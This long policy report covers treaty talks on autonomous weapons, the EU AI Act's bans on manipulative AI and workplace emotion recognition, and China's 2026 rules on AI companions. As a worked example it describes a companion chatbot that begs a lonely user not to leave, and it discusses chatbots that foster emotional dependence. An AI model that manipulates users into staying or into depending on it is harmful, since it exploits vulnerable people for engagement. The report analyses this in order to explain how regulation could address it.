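A construction test fits autonomous target selection badly because the parts it would cover, a camera and a processor, are also found in filming drones, some of which can already follow a cyclist. Under a purpose test, the maker could say that the tank-recognition software is there to help the pilot. A behaviour test fits best, because the concern is whether a person or the weapon picks the target, but the crew may be able to change that in a menu.

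People also disagree about what counts as choosing a target. A commander who sends a drone to one road for one hour, to attack only tanks, has chosen the place, the time and the type of target, while the software selects which tank to attack. Some people would call that human control and others would not, and no measurement of the drone can settle the disagreement. With lasers, everyone understood the question of what the designers intended, even though the answer was hard to prove.

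### Weapons that already pick their targets

Some weapons have worked this way for decades. The US Navy has mounted Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, on its ships since 1980. In automatic mode it finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles by itself, because the crew would have only seconds to react. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. Its crew chooses the area, but nobody approves the particular radar it attacks.

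The evidence is weaker for autonomous weapons that target people. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces there had attacked retreating fighters with weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, which the panel said could strike without a data link to its operator. The panel did not establish that a drone had picked out a person on its own, and the manufacturer said an operator had to approve each attack.

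In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that fly the last stretch by themselves after a pilot has marked the target. The company Auterion said in 2025 that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 kits that add this ability to drones. These drones don't choose their own targets, but a single update could enable them to.

By September 2026, countries were already using weapons able to select and attack targets without human intervention, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) describes their growing use in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars, but it seems to count drones broadly, and pilots still fly many of them. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), even activists say that armies have used independently striking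 drones only in select instances.

Whether a ban would still be preemptive depends on its scope. A ban on drones that search for people and kill them without approval could probably still come before they are widely used, but banning every weapon that selects its own targets would be more than forty years late and would take away a ship's defence against missiles.

### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

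The CCW's parties decided in November 2013 to hold a first meeting on autonomous weapons, which took place in May 2014. Since 2017, most of the talks have taken place in a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all parties. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven nonbinding guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons.

The CCW decides by consensus, so one country can block a proposal that all the others support. Human Rights Watch (2024) blames this rule for the lack of progress and accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of exploiting it.

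Most supporters of a treaty want it to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, which is known as a two-tier approach. In 2021 the ICRC proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and all those designed or used to attack people. For the rest, it proposed limiting the types of target and where and how long the weapons operate, and requiring that a person be able to step in. A gun like Phalanx could stay legal under these rules if it fired only at missiles and its crew could switch it off.

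Other versions of the first tier prohibit only weapons that cannot comply with the existing laws of war. More governments can accept that, but it adds little, because using such a weapon is already illegal. The ICRC's version would prohibit some weapons that armies could otherwise use lawfully.

On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted a report containing elements of a possible instrument. The report defines an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Because the definition is based on what a weapon does, it can cover a drone, a ship or a missile battery.

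The legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026) that the agreement hides some disputes. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon. That left out, for example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. The final text requires only that the components be "operating together". The group's chair said the meaning had not changed, but Sari doubts it. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and the best-placed launcher may fire. The combination can differ from one attack to the next, so it is not always possible to say in advance which machines make up the weapon.

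The definition also depends on what a system is capable of, so Sari thinks it could cover sensors that merely might contribute to an attack. States might then have to give those sensors the legal review that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons.

The word "capable" also matters for the drone in the example. After its last update, the drone can choose its own targets, so the definition, read literally, covers it even if its crew always keeps that function switched off. An investigator would not have to prove how the crew used the drone, but the definition could also cover many weapons that soldiers keep under close control. This breadth has little effect on governments for now, because the definition does not prohibit anything. They would have more reason to contest it if a treaty banned the weapons it covers.

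Supporters of a treaty have also gone to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto but resolutions on disarmament do not bind states. Austria introduced the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and it passed by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against it, and China, Israel and Iran were among those that abstained (Human Rights Watch, 2024). In 2024 the assembly's disarmament committee backed a second resolution by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions.

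Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that the committee approved a resolution in November 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The resolution urged the CCW to finish its elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations. The latest resolution had 163 supporters, according to the campaign's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These majorities are large, but Austria and Russia each have one vote, and a ban depends much more on what Russia does.

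### The Review Conference of November 2026

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, was the obvious place to start them. In October a group of 50 states led by Ireland, including France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico, called for a strict negotiating mandate. They wanted experts to meet for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft protocol that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed completing a binding treaty within a year.

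The United States mostly wanted each state to set its own controls in line with the existing laws of war. Its position had hardened. It voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but against a similar one in 2025, warning of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. India has argued that binding rules would be premature. In September 2026, Lex International, which funds and campaigns for work on a treaty, still counted India among the main opponents of negotiations.

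China's position is more ambiguous. In 2018 it said that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. It later limited the weapons it considered unacceptable to those that, among other things, could not be stopped once launched and could learn and expand their own abilities. No army would want a weapon it could not switch off, so China could support such a ban and give up almost nothing, while investing heavily in other autonomous weapons.

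Russia resisted most openly. It held up the agenda on the opening day in a dispute over observers' rights (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the rest of the week. Løvold works for Lex International, so he is hardly neutral, but news reports agree with him about the result.

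A clear majority had backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon it proposed a "framework protocol", which puzzled delegates because the CCW is already a framework for protocols. During the night, supporters scaled back their proposal to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still referred to negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions", the words Guterres had used in his appeal to the conference. Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and by half past three both had been removed.

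The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explains that governments have two years to suggest rules, which may be binding or optional. Some negotiators told NPR that this was better than nothing and kept the UN process alive. They are right, but a single state can still block the result.

The consensus rule let a few states block the majority, but it doesn't explain why they wanted to. The laser ban passed under the same rule after the United States dropped its opposition.

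### Are lasers a good precedent?

In *Precedent for Preemption* (2015), Human Rights Watch argued that the ban on blinding lasers could serve as a model for banning fully autonomous weapons. States had outlawed the lasers because they could foresee the harm, without waiting for large numbers of victims. Opponents of the laser ban had said that existing law was enough and that a ban would endanger useful technology, and opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons were making the same arguments. The 1995 laser ban had addressed the concern about useful technology by defining the prohibited weapons narrowly. Human Rights Watch thought a treaty could separate fully autonomous weapons from other military robots in a similar way.

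Rebecca Crootof replied the same month that blinding lasers were a poor precedent because autonomous weapons mostly lacked the features that had made lasers easy to ban. Armies had substitutes for blinding lasers, but no substitute could match some abilities of autonomous weapons, such as reacting faster than a person, and armies already relied on some of these weapons. Autonomous weapons also need not cause any special kind of injury, since a bullet makes the same wound whether a person or a program aimed it.

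Events since 2015 have mostly supported Crootof's view. Jamming in Ukraine has made autonomy more valuable, and the United States has moved away from international rules, whereas it moved towards them in 1995. The definition of September 2026 supports Human Rights Watch's position by showing that states can at least describe the weapon. The group was also right that waiting would make a ban harder, although Russia and the United States would probably not have accepted one in 2015 either.

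Crootof preferred regulation to a ban, but the conference would not commit even to negotiating restrictions. Autonomous weapons are hard to ban because they are militarily valuable, and that seems to make them hard to regulate too.

The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer added landmines to the comparison in *How (not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021). They supported binding rules but thought campaigners had borrowed a strategy from earlier bans that did not suit autonomous weapons. Campaigners against mines could show the public thousands of people who had lost limbs, and those against blinding lasers could describe one device and one horrifying injury. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had few known victims to point to, and autonomy could take many forms.

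Rosert and Sauer advised campaigners to talk about human control over a weapon's functions instead of a category of weapon. They also recommended relying less on the claim that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians, because better software could weaken it. The argument from human dignity, that a machine should not decide to kill a person, does not depend on how accurate the machine is.

The expert group's definition lists functions, so it follows the first piece of advice fairly closely. That helped states agree on wording in September, but it didn't make Russia or the United States any more willing to negotiate in November. The advice about dignity is harder to test. Dignity is a clear reason to ban weapons that target people, but a much weaker reason to ban a drone that attacks an empty tank.

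Supporters of a landmine ban got around the consensus rule by leaving the CCW and writing their own treaty in 1997. Løvold thinks that states serious about autonomous weapons will now have to go elsewhere too. A treaty written without Russia and the United States could make such weapons less respectable and discourage other states from buying them. But it would not bind the countries most likely to build them, and those countries' neighbours would have a strong reason to stay out as well.

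### What an inspector could see

Suppose a treaty required a person to approve every strike, and inspectors obtained one of the drones from the road. They could identify the camera and perhaps find the software that recognises tanks. But they could not tell whether a pilot had approved the last attack, because the same drone and software can attack with or without approval. The owner could also remove the software before the inspection and reinstall it afterwards.

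The victims' injuries would not help either, because an explosive does the same damage whether a person or the weapon chose the target. A blinding laser, by contrast, leaves a distinctive injury. Radio signals offer a clue at best, because a drone that transmitted nothing may have picked its own target, or it may have lost its link after a pilot marked the target.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who support a ban, suggested a partial solution in 2013. Each weapon would keep a sealed record of every attack, including the video the operator saw and the operator's command. The army would give an international body a short code calculated from the record, and the code would no longer match if anyone altered the record. After a suspicious strike, investigators could ask to see the original record.

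This could expose a forged record, but only if an army installed the system honestly and handed over wartime files when asked. Even then, the record would show only that somebody had pressed a button. In 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that officers often spent about 20 seconds checking each person marked as a target by an AI system called Lavender, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The Israeli military disputed his account of how it chose targets. If he was right, each strike had a human approval on record, although the officer had done little to choose the target.

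## The European Union's ban on manipulative AI and emotion recognition

The European Union can pass a law even when some member states object, and its authorities can fine companies that break it. The talks on autonomous weapons could do neither. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the prohibitions in its Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025 (Radel-Cormann, *Prohibited AI practices*, 2025).

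The three prohibitions that matter most for emotional and humanlike AI cover manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, and software that infers the emotions of workers and students. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, included versions of the first two in its original proposal. According to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), legislators added the ban on emotion recognition later. The paper credits campaign groups such as EDRi and Access Now with an important role in protecting fundamental rights.

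Two days after the bans took effect, the European Commission published guidelines on how it interprets them. Its *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) explains that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word. The guidelines themselves, *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, recommend reading the bans narrowly, on the grounds that violations interfere the most with other people's freedoms and bring the highest fines.

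### The earlier bans on subliminal advertising

The first prohibition begins with subliminal techniques, which influence people without their noticing. In 1957 the American market researcher James Vicary claimed to have raised sales of Coca-Cola and popcorn by flashing "Drink Coca-Cola" and "Eat popcorn" on a cinema screen too briefly for the audience to see. American broadcasters soon barred the technique in their own code, and Britain later banned it in its television law. Vicary admitted in 1962 that the experiment had been a gimmick with too little data to mean anything. The European Community nevertheless banned subliminal advertising on television in 1989.

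Broadcasters lost almost nothing when subliminal advertising was banned, since nobody had shown that the messages sold popcorn. The rule was also simple. The current EU directive on audiovisual media bans subliminal techniques in advertising, whether or not anyone buys anything. The AI Act requires much more of the authority that enforces it, probably because it also covers "manipulative" techniques, and a flat ban on those could catch a lot of ordinary advertising.

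### What an authority must prove

The ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), applies to companies that sell or supply an AI system in the EU and to organisations that use one. An authority must establish three further elements:

1. **Technique.** The system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
2. **Material distortion of behaviour.** The technique is meant to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or has that effect, and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The impairment must be appreciable.
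3. **Significant harm.** The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm. The second element can be met through either a purpose test or an effect test, whereas a violation of the 1977 treaty on environmental warfare requires both a hostile purpose and a large effect. But the third element is always an effect test, even for a company that set out to manipulate people.

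### A chatbot that begs its user to stay

Suppose a man who lives alone talks to a companion chatbot every evening. When he types that he is going to bed, the chatbot replies that it will be lonely and begs him not to leave. He usually stays for another hour.

The plea best fits the term "purposefully manipulative". The European Commission applies that term to techniques that are designed to undermine, or objectively aim to undermine, a person's free choice, typically by exploiting psychological weaknesses. The ban can apply even if the person notices the pressure but cannot resist it. The plea is not subliminal, because he can read it. It may be deceptive, since the chatbot claims a feeling that it presumably does not have, but the company could answer that he knows he is talking to software.

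The guidelines cover manipulation even if no one at the company intended it, for example if a chatbot learned to plead during training because users rewarded it. They make an exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", if the company has taken suitable precautions. Learned manipulation is hard to distinguish from incidental manipulation.

Distortion is harder to prove. The man stays up later than he planned, but he knows what time it is, and a minor influence is not enough. The company could also argue that the plea is lawful persuasion, which the guidelines leave outside the ban. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a system is likely to count as lawful persuasion if it works transparently, supports free and informed consent and obeys other relevant law. An authority would normally consider how the average person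 in the affected group would respond, but it can look at particular individuals when the manipulation is highly personalised.

One lost hour of sleep is not a significant harm, but months of lost sleep and growing dependence on the chatbot might be. The guidelines cover harm that builds up over time, and an authority can act before harm occurs if it is reasonably likely. One of their examples of psychological harm is very close to this case. It describes a companionship app that uses "anthropomorphic features and emotional cues" to make users emotionally dependent, with suicidal behaviour among the possible results. But the company could reply that the man was already depressed for reasons it could not have foreseen, and the guidelines allow that defence in principle.

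A single plea is therefore almost certainly legal. The company would face much more legal risk if it knew that the pleas kept vulnerable users awake for months and did nothing about it. The best evidence would be in its own files, such as records of an experiment in which it compared several goodbye messages and kept the one that held users longest. Researchers' measures of manipulation in chatbots could help prove the manipulative technique, but not the harm.

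The second prohibition, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". It does not require proof of a manipulative technique, but the system must still distort behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The guidelines give extreme poverty as an example of such a situation but exclude loneliness, because anyone can be lonely. This ban therefore does not help the man in the example unless he also belongs to a protected group.

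A 13-year-old who received the same pleas would have a better case. The guidelines say that children are especially prone to becoming attached to AI, and that a harm too small to count for an adult may be significant for a child. One of their examples is a toy that rewards a child for climbing furniture and handling sharp objects. The ban would cover that toy but still allow the sale of AI toys in general, unlike the toy laws in New York and California.

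A law clinic at Sciences Po, a French university, examined these rules with BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, and tested Replika, Character AI and Snapchat's My AI. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) found that EU law is promising but of limited practical use against manipulative designs that cause dependency. This seems plausible, because such designs stay legal until someone can connect them to a serious harm.

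### Reading a worker's face

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies without proof of distortion or harm. The two main justifications in the Act's preamble are that the science behind such systems is weak, so they may be unreliable or discriminatory, and that workers and students are in a poor position to refuse them.

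Before the ban, companies including HireVue, Emotiv and Cogito had developed technology that they claimed could give insight into employees' emotions, according to Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025). In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority used existing law to order Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in its voice recordings, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. The ban was therefore not strictly preemptive, although it may have come before such monitoring was common.

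The guidelines limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, which the Act defines as personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. This includes data from a face or voice and, according to the law firm Freshfields, from the rhythm of someone's typing. Written text is not biometric data, and a summary by the law firm CMS, *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, lists emotion inferred from it as outside the ban.

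An employer that uses software to infer a call-centre worker's anger from a webcam image breaks the law, but inferring it from a message she sends to a colleague does not break this rule. The table applies the guidelines to similar cases.

| What the software does | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| Infers a worker's anger from her face or tone of voice | Yes |
| Infers her anger from the words of her emails | No, because the words are not biometric data |
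| Infers her mood from how she types | Yes, if typing patterns count as biometric data |
| Detects that a pilot is tired | No, because fatigue is a physical state and not an emotion |
| Monitors staff for stress or burnout through their voices | Yes, because general well-being does not count as a medical reason |
| Infers a customer's mood from his face | No, provided that it does not also track the staff |

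The distinction between faces and text has some scientific basis, since a frown can mean concentration while a message may state plainly that its author is angry. But it does not address the imbalance of power, because a worker is no freer to refuse when her employer analyses her emails instead of her face, and language models have made analysing text cheap. An employer could perhaps even transcribe her calls and analyse only the transcript. Data protection law may still restrict this, but the AI Act's ban probably would not. The ban is partly a construction test, because it depends on what kind of data goes into the software, so a maker can design around it, as with other such tests.

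The Commission reads the exceptions narrowly. The medical exception covers only therapeutic uses of devices with a CE mark showing that they meet EU medical rules. The safety exception covers threats to life and health but not theft or fraud. Both require an explicit need, and employers may not reuse the data for anything else.

The settings covered are broad by comparison and include job interviews, university admissions and work done from home. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives an AI system that monitors students' or teachers' attention as an example of a banned practice.

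The Future of Privacy Forum finds it unclear whether the ban covers a product that can infer emotions but is mainly used for something else, such as a meeting transcriber. Freshfields thinks the guidelines extend the ban to software that infers intentions, for example by predicting from an employee's face on video calls that she will resign, but the Future of Privacy Forum considers the point unsettled.

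### Simulated emotion stays legal

The AI Act bans some software that reads emotions but does not ban software that simulates them. A companion chatbot may tell its user it is sad, jealous or in love, and this violates Article 5 only if an authority can prove every element of manipulation or exploitation. China's 2026 rules are more direct because they prohibit inducing dependence. The AI Act also allows the chatbot to infer its user's emotions from his messages, because he is not at work and his words are not biometric data.

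Article 50 of the Act requires providers to design AI systems that talk to people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026 and is fairly easy to check, because an inspector can open the app and look for the notice.

Disclosure helps most when someone might mistake the chatbot for a person, and much less when a user knows the companion is software and is attached to it anyway. A chatbot that said "I am an AI, and I will be lonely without you" would satisfy the disclosure duty. The European Commission considers that a visible notice reduces the risk of deception, but accepts that a chatbot with such a notice can still influence people strongly, in which case the ban on manipulation may apply.

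### Enforcement and the burden on companies

National authorities enforce the prohibitions, either on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. Member states had until August 2025, six months after the bans took effect, to name these authorities. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, acknowledges delays in setting up national enforcement.

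The amendment moved some supervision to the AI Office, a part of the Commission. The office now supervises most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as those built into very large platforms and search engines. It can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines. A national authority will usually supervise a start-up that builds a companion on another company's model. In either case, investigators can ask for internal experiments and design documents, which no inspector could do under the protocol on blinding lasers, so a purpose test is more practical here than it was for weapons.

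The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two, as Jarovsky explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). An AI companion start-up with a turnover of €1 million could therefore be fined at most €70,000, which may not deter it much if its whole business depends on keeping users attached.

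The European Union also acknowledged that complying with the Act had been more burdensome than expected, because technical standards and national arrangements were late. The July amendment postponed to December 2027 many duties for "high-risk" systems, which include emotion recognition systems used outside workplaces and schools. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who steered the amendment through the European Parliament, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". But legislators kept all the existing prohibitions and added two more. Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

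### The 2026 ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent

The new prohibitions cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Many of the latter are "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

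These bans came after the systems had already spread. The European Union cited their "deployment and widespread use" as a reason for amending Article 5. By then legislators knew what the apps did and that they mostly hurt women, so they could write a more precise rule than the ban on manipulation.

A company may not put a system on the market if its intended purpose is to make such material, or if it makes the material in a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" way and lacks reasonable safeguards. The second condition is close to a behaviour test. An authority can ask an image generator for a fake nude several times, see what it produces, and then examine the safeguards. It does not have to show that any particular picture caused significant harm.

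Experience with real products also made the exceptions easier to write. The rule does not cover cartoonish pictures, medical images or clothing try-on apps that expose nothing intimate. It does not stop companies from developing the ability to generate images, and the ban on child abuse material allows authorised safety testing. An organisation that uses a general image tool for lawful work does not break the rule just because the tool's maker neglected safeguards.

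Legislators could write a similar rule for companion chatbots. It might prohibit selling one that foreseeably and repeatedly pleads with users who say goodbye, unless its maker has taken reasonable steps to prevent this. An inspector could test for such pleading in an afternoon, without first finding a user who had come to serious harm. Deciding which pleas to include would be difficult, since "Are you sure? We haven't finished your essay" also asks the user to stay.

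Waiting made the image ban easier to write but did not help the people already depicted in circulating fake nudes. The ban covers open-source systems, but it cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded. The Act generally exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The Commission does not extend that exemption to criminal activity, so whether the exemption protects someone who makes these images at home may depend on national criminal law.

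## China's rules on humanlike AI companions

China regulates emotional dependence on AI companions more directly than the EU does. Its Interim Measures on humanlike AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, forbid companies from making emotional dependence a goal of the service for users of any age. They also forbid companies from offering minors a virtual partner or relative. Around the time the Measures took effect, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent removed custom characters from their main chatbots, although the Measures do not prohibit such characters for adults.

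### From the draft to the final text

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules on 27 December 2025. The official Chinese text (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) covered any AI product that simulates human personality, thinking and communication style and interacts emotionally with people. Singer and Sheehan (2026) pointed out in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* that this could have included almost every public chatbot, because most will respond emotionally to a user who prompts them to.

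Singer and Sheehan expected a technical standard to define "emotional interaction". They described a proposal by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who sits on the standards committee. A conversation would count if it met two of three criteria: the software recognises the user's emotions, this affects its answers, and it uses a "structured empathetic style". A homework assistant would meet the first two if it detected that a student was upset about failing a test and explained the next problem more gently. Hong's test is fairly precise, but it would cover behaviour that most people would call good teaching.

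Five government bodies issued the final text on 10 April 2026. Article 2 now covers only services that provide sustained emotional interaction, according to a law firm's full Japanese translation (シティユーワ法律事務所, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). It excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research if they involve no such interaction. The homework assistant can therefore be kind to the student after a bad test. It may fall under the rules if she confides in it every night for months, but the Measures don't define "sustained".

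The definition was not the only thing that changed.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minors | Companionship allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives. Under-14s need a guardian's consent for other humanlike services. |
| Older users | No simulation of their relatives | Guidance and risk warnings |
| A user who speaks of suicide | A person takes over the conversation | The provider intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
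| Training AI on users' chats | Only with the user's separate consent | Separate consent needed only for sensitive personal information |
| Fines | None of its own | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

A Beijing lawyer, Zhao Wenya, had told Sixth Tone that the draft's "very strict" safety duties would be hard to carry out. Some changes in the final rules made them easier. The draft's human takeover would have required staff on call at all hours, and Singer and Sheehan cite the scholar Jeremy Daum's worry that a stranger appearing in a private conversation could make a crisis worse. The final rules are stricter than the draft for minors, because parents can no longer consent to their child having a virtual boyfriend.

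The Measures apply to services offered to the public in China. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) concludes that the Measures probably don't cover research, internal use, or providers based abroad.

### What companies may not do

The clearest prohibition is in Article 14, which bars virtual relatives, virtual partners and other virtual intimate relationships for anyone under 18. The ban applies without proof of harm. An inspector can check compliance by registering as a 15-year-old and seeing which characters the app offers. But the text doesn't define intimacy, so a company could argue that a virtual best friend is allowed.

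Two other articles deal with dependence among users of any age. Article 10 is a purpose test. It prohibits providers from aiming to replace users' social contact, control their minds, or induce addiction or dependence.

Article 8 is closer to an effect test. It prohibits excessively pandering to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging users' real relationships. It is unclear whether an authority must prove all three. Latham & Watkins puts "and" before the last item, while Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* uses "or". If "and" is right, officials would have to show that a chatbot had harmed someone's friendships or marriage, which is about as hard as proving harm under the AI Act.

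Article 19 may do more for the man whose chatbot begs him not to go to bed. When a user asks to leave by button, voice or keyword, the provider must promptly stop the service and may not prolong the conversation. If he types "exit" and the chatbot pleads with him to stay, the company has broken the rule, and nobody has to show that he lost sleep. An inspector could test for this behaviour in a few minutes. If he only types that he is tired, however, the company could reply that he never asked to leave.

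### What companies must do

The remaining rules allow the product to stay on the market but impose duties on providers. Providers must tell all users that they are dealing with AI, and must repeat this in a pop-up or similar notice when someone shows signs of excessive dependence. Article 18 also requires them to remind all users about the time after every two hours of continuous use, though Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* describes this reminder as applying only to users who seem addicted.

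Providers must identify minors and switch them to a minor mode with options such as time limits and regular reminders of reality. They must also let parents receive risk alerts, see a summary of their child's use, block particular characters and limit spending.

If a user becomes extremely distressed, the chatbot must try to calm them and encourage them to seek help. If the user seems about to attempt suicide, or is losing a large amount of money, the provider must step in and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. To make this possible, companies must collect age and contact details at registration, so users give up some privacy.

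### How officials check compliance

Officials don't start by testing chatbots themselves. The system works mainly through paperwork, in five steps:

1. **Trigger.** A company must assess a service's safety when it launches the service or adds humanlike functions, when new technology changes the service substantially, when it reaches 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users, or when it poses a risk to national security or the public interest. Regulators can also order an assessment.
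2. **Assessment.** The company examines its own safeguards, training data, handling of crises, protection of minors and older people, complaints, and repairs of earlier faults. It also reports how many users it has, how old they are and how long they use the service.
3. **Filing.** The company sends the report to the internet regulator of its province, which reviews such reports every year. The regulator can order a new assessment if the company skipped one, and can inspect its premises. Providers also register their algorithms under rules from 2022.
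4. **App stores.** Stores must check that an app has its assessment and registration in order, and must refuse, flag, suspend or remove apps that break the rules.
5. **Penalties.** Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators start with a warning or public criticism and a deadline, and can stop the company from registering new users. If it refuses to comply or the case is serious, they order it to stop the service and may fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the violation has harmed someone's life or health, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan.

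The fines are small. The maximum for a serious case without physical harm is about $15,000, the same amount New York's toy law allows for a single day. An order to shut down or removal from app stores is a much greater threat to a company.

Just Security points out that the assessment doesn't score emotional dependence as a separate category, although preventing it is a main aim of the rules. Dependence may show up indirectly, for instance in hours of use, but three hours a night could mean that someone can't stop or that they enjoy a long role-playing game. The company also writes the report itself, and the Measures do not require officials to approve it before launch.

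董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, propose adding risk tests before launch and defining the key terms with a general rule and a list of examples. In 中国新闻周刊's magazine report on the rules, *“擦边”，一夜终结* (2026), Liu Wei, who runs a human-computer interaction laboratory in Beijing, suggested more concrete signs of a violation. A chatbot would break the rules if it built an exclusive relationship with the user and disparaged their real ones, or if it agreed with their every bleak thought. Inspectors could test for both, but Liu warned that attachment grows over many conversations, so a quick check may miss it.

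### What ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent removed

All three companies had let users talk to "agents" in their apps. An agent could be a tutor or work assistant, or a lover with a fixed name, personality and voice. Tencent removed agents from its Yuanbao app on 30 June. On the evening of 3 July, ByteDance told Doubao users that the app's agents would go offline on 15 July because of "product function adjustments" (Chen, 2026, *Are we human?*). Alibaba announced the next morning that Qwen's humanlike and user-made agents would end on 10 July and the rest on 15 July.

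Doubao had roughly 345 million monthly users in March 2026 and Qwen about 166 million, according to Just Security. These figures are for all users of the apps, but people in the industry told 中国新闻周刊 that relatively few users had agents and that the feature was not central to the big companies' business.

Some of those users were devastated. A woman whom the magazine calls Cheng Lu cried when she saw the notice. For more than a year she had talked to her agent, which was modelled on a television character, about everything from her health to whether to buy water before an exam. Another woman had lost her boyfriend in a car accident in late June and had made an agent with a clone of his voice. She felt she had lost him again when she learned, four days after finishing the agent, that Doubao would delete it.

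Others were relieved, including parents who had worried about how much their small children used AI companions. A third user, Li Ziyi, did not object to protecting children but complained that the companies had removed everything without separating adults from minors or good content from bad.

Doubao gave users until 15 October to save their conversations, while Qwen cut off access when it closed the service. *告别“赛博恋人”？* (程, 2026), a Beijing News report, notes that Doubao's notice also pointed users to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app, where they could create new characters.

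### Did the rules require the removal?

ByteDance removed custom characters from one app but referred users to another, Maoxiang, where it continued to offer them. This is the best evidence that the Measures did not ban such characters, since the company would hardly have done this if it believed otherwise. Huang Wenhong, a researcher quoted in 科技日报's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026), described the rules as a guardrail for custom agents, not a brake on them.

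Companies had good reasons to be cautious, though. *拟人化互动服务之变* (冯, 2026), a Southern Metropolis Daily investigation, quotes Zhang Linghan, who heads an AI law institute at China University of Political Science and Law. She explained that an agent built as a tool can acquire an emotional memory and gradually become a companion, which would bring it under the rules. The platforms had too many user-made agents to check one by one, so they shut off access to be safe. Zhang thought the hardest part of the rules was that they set no measurable threshold for what counts as inducing addiction or for when to step in if a user is distressed.

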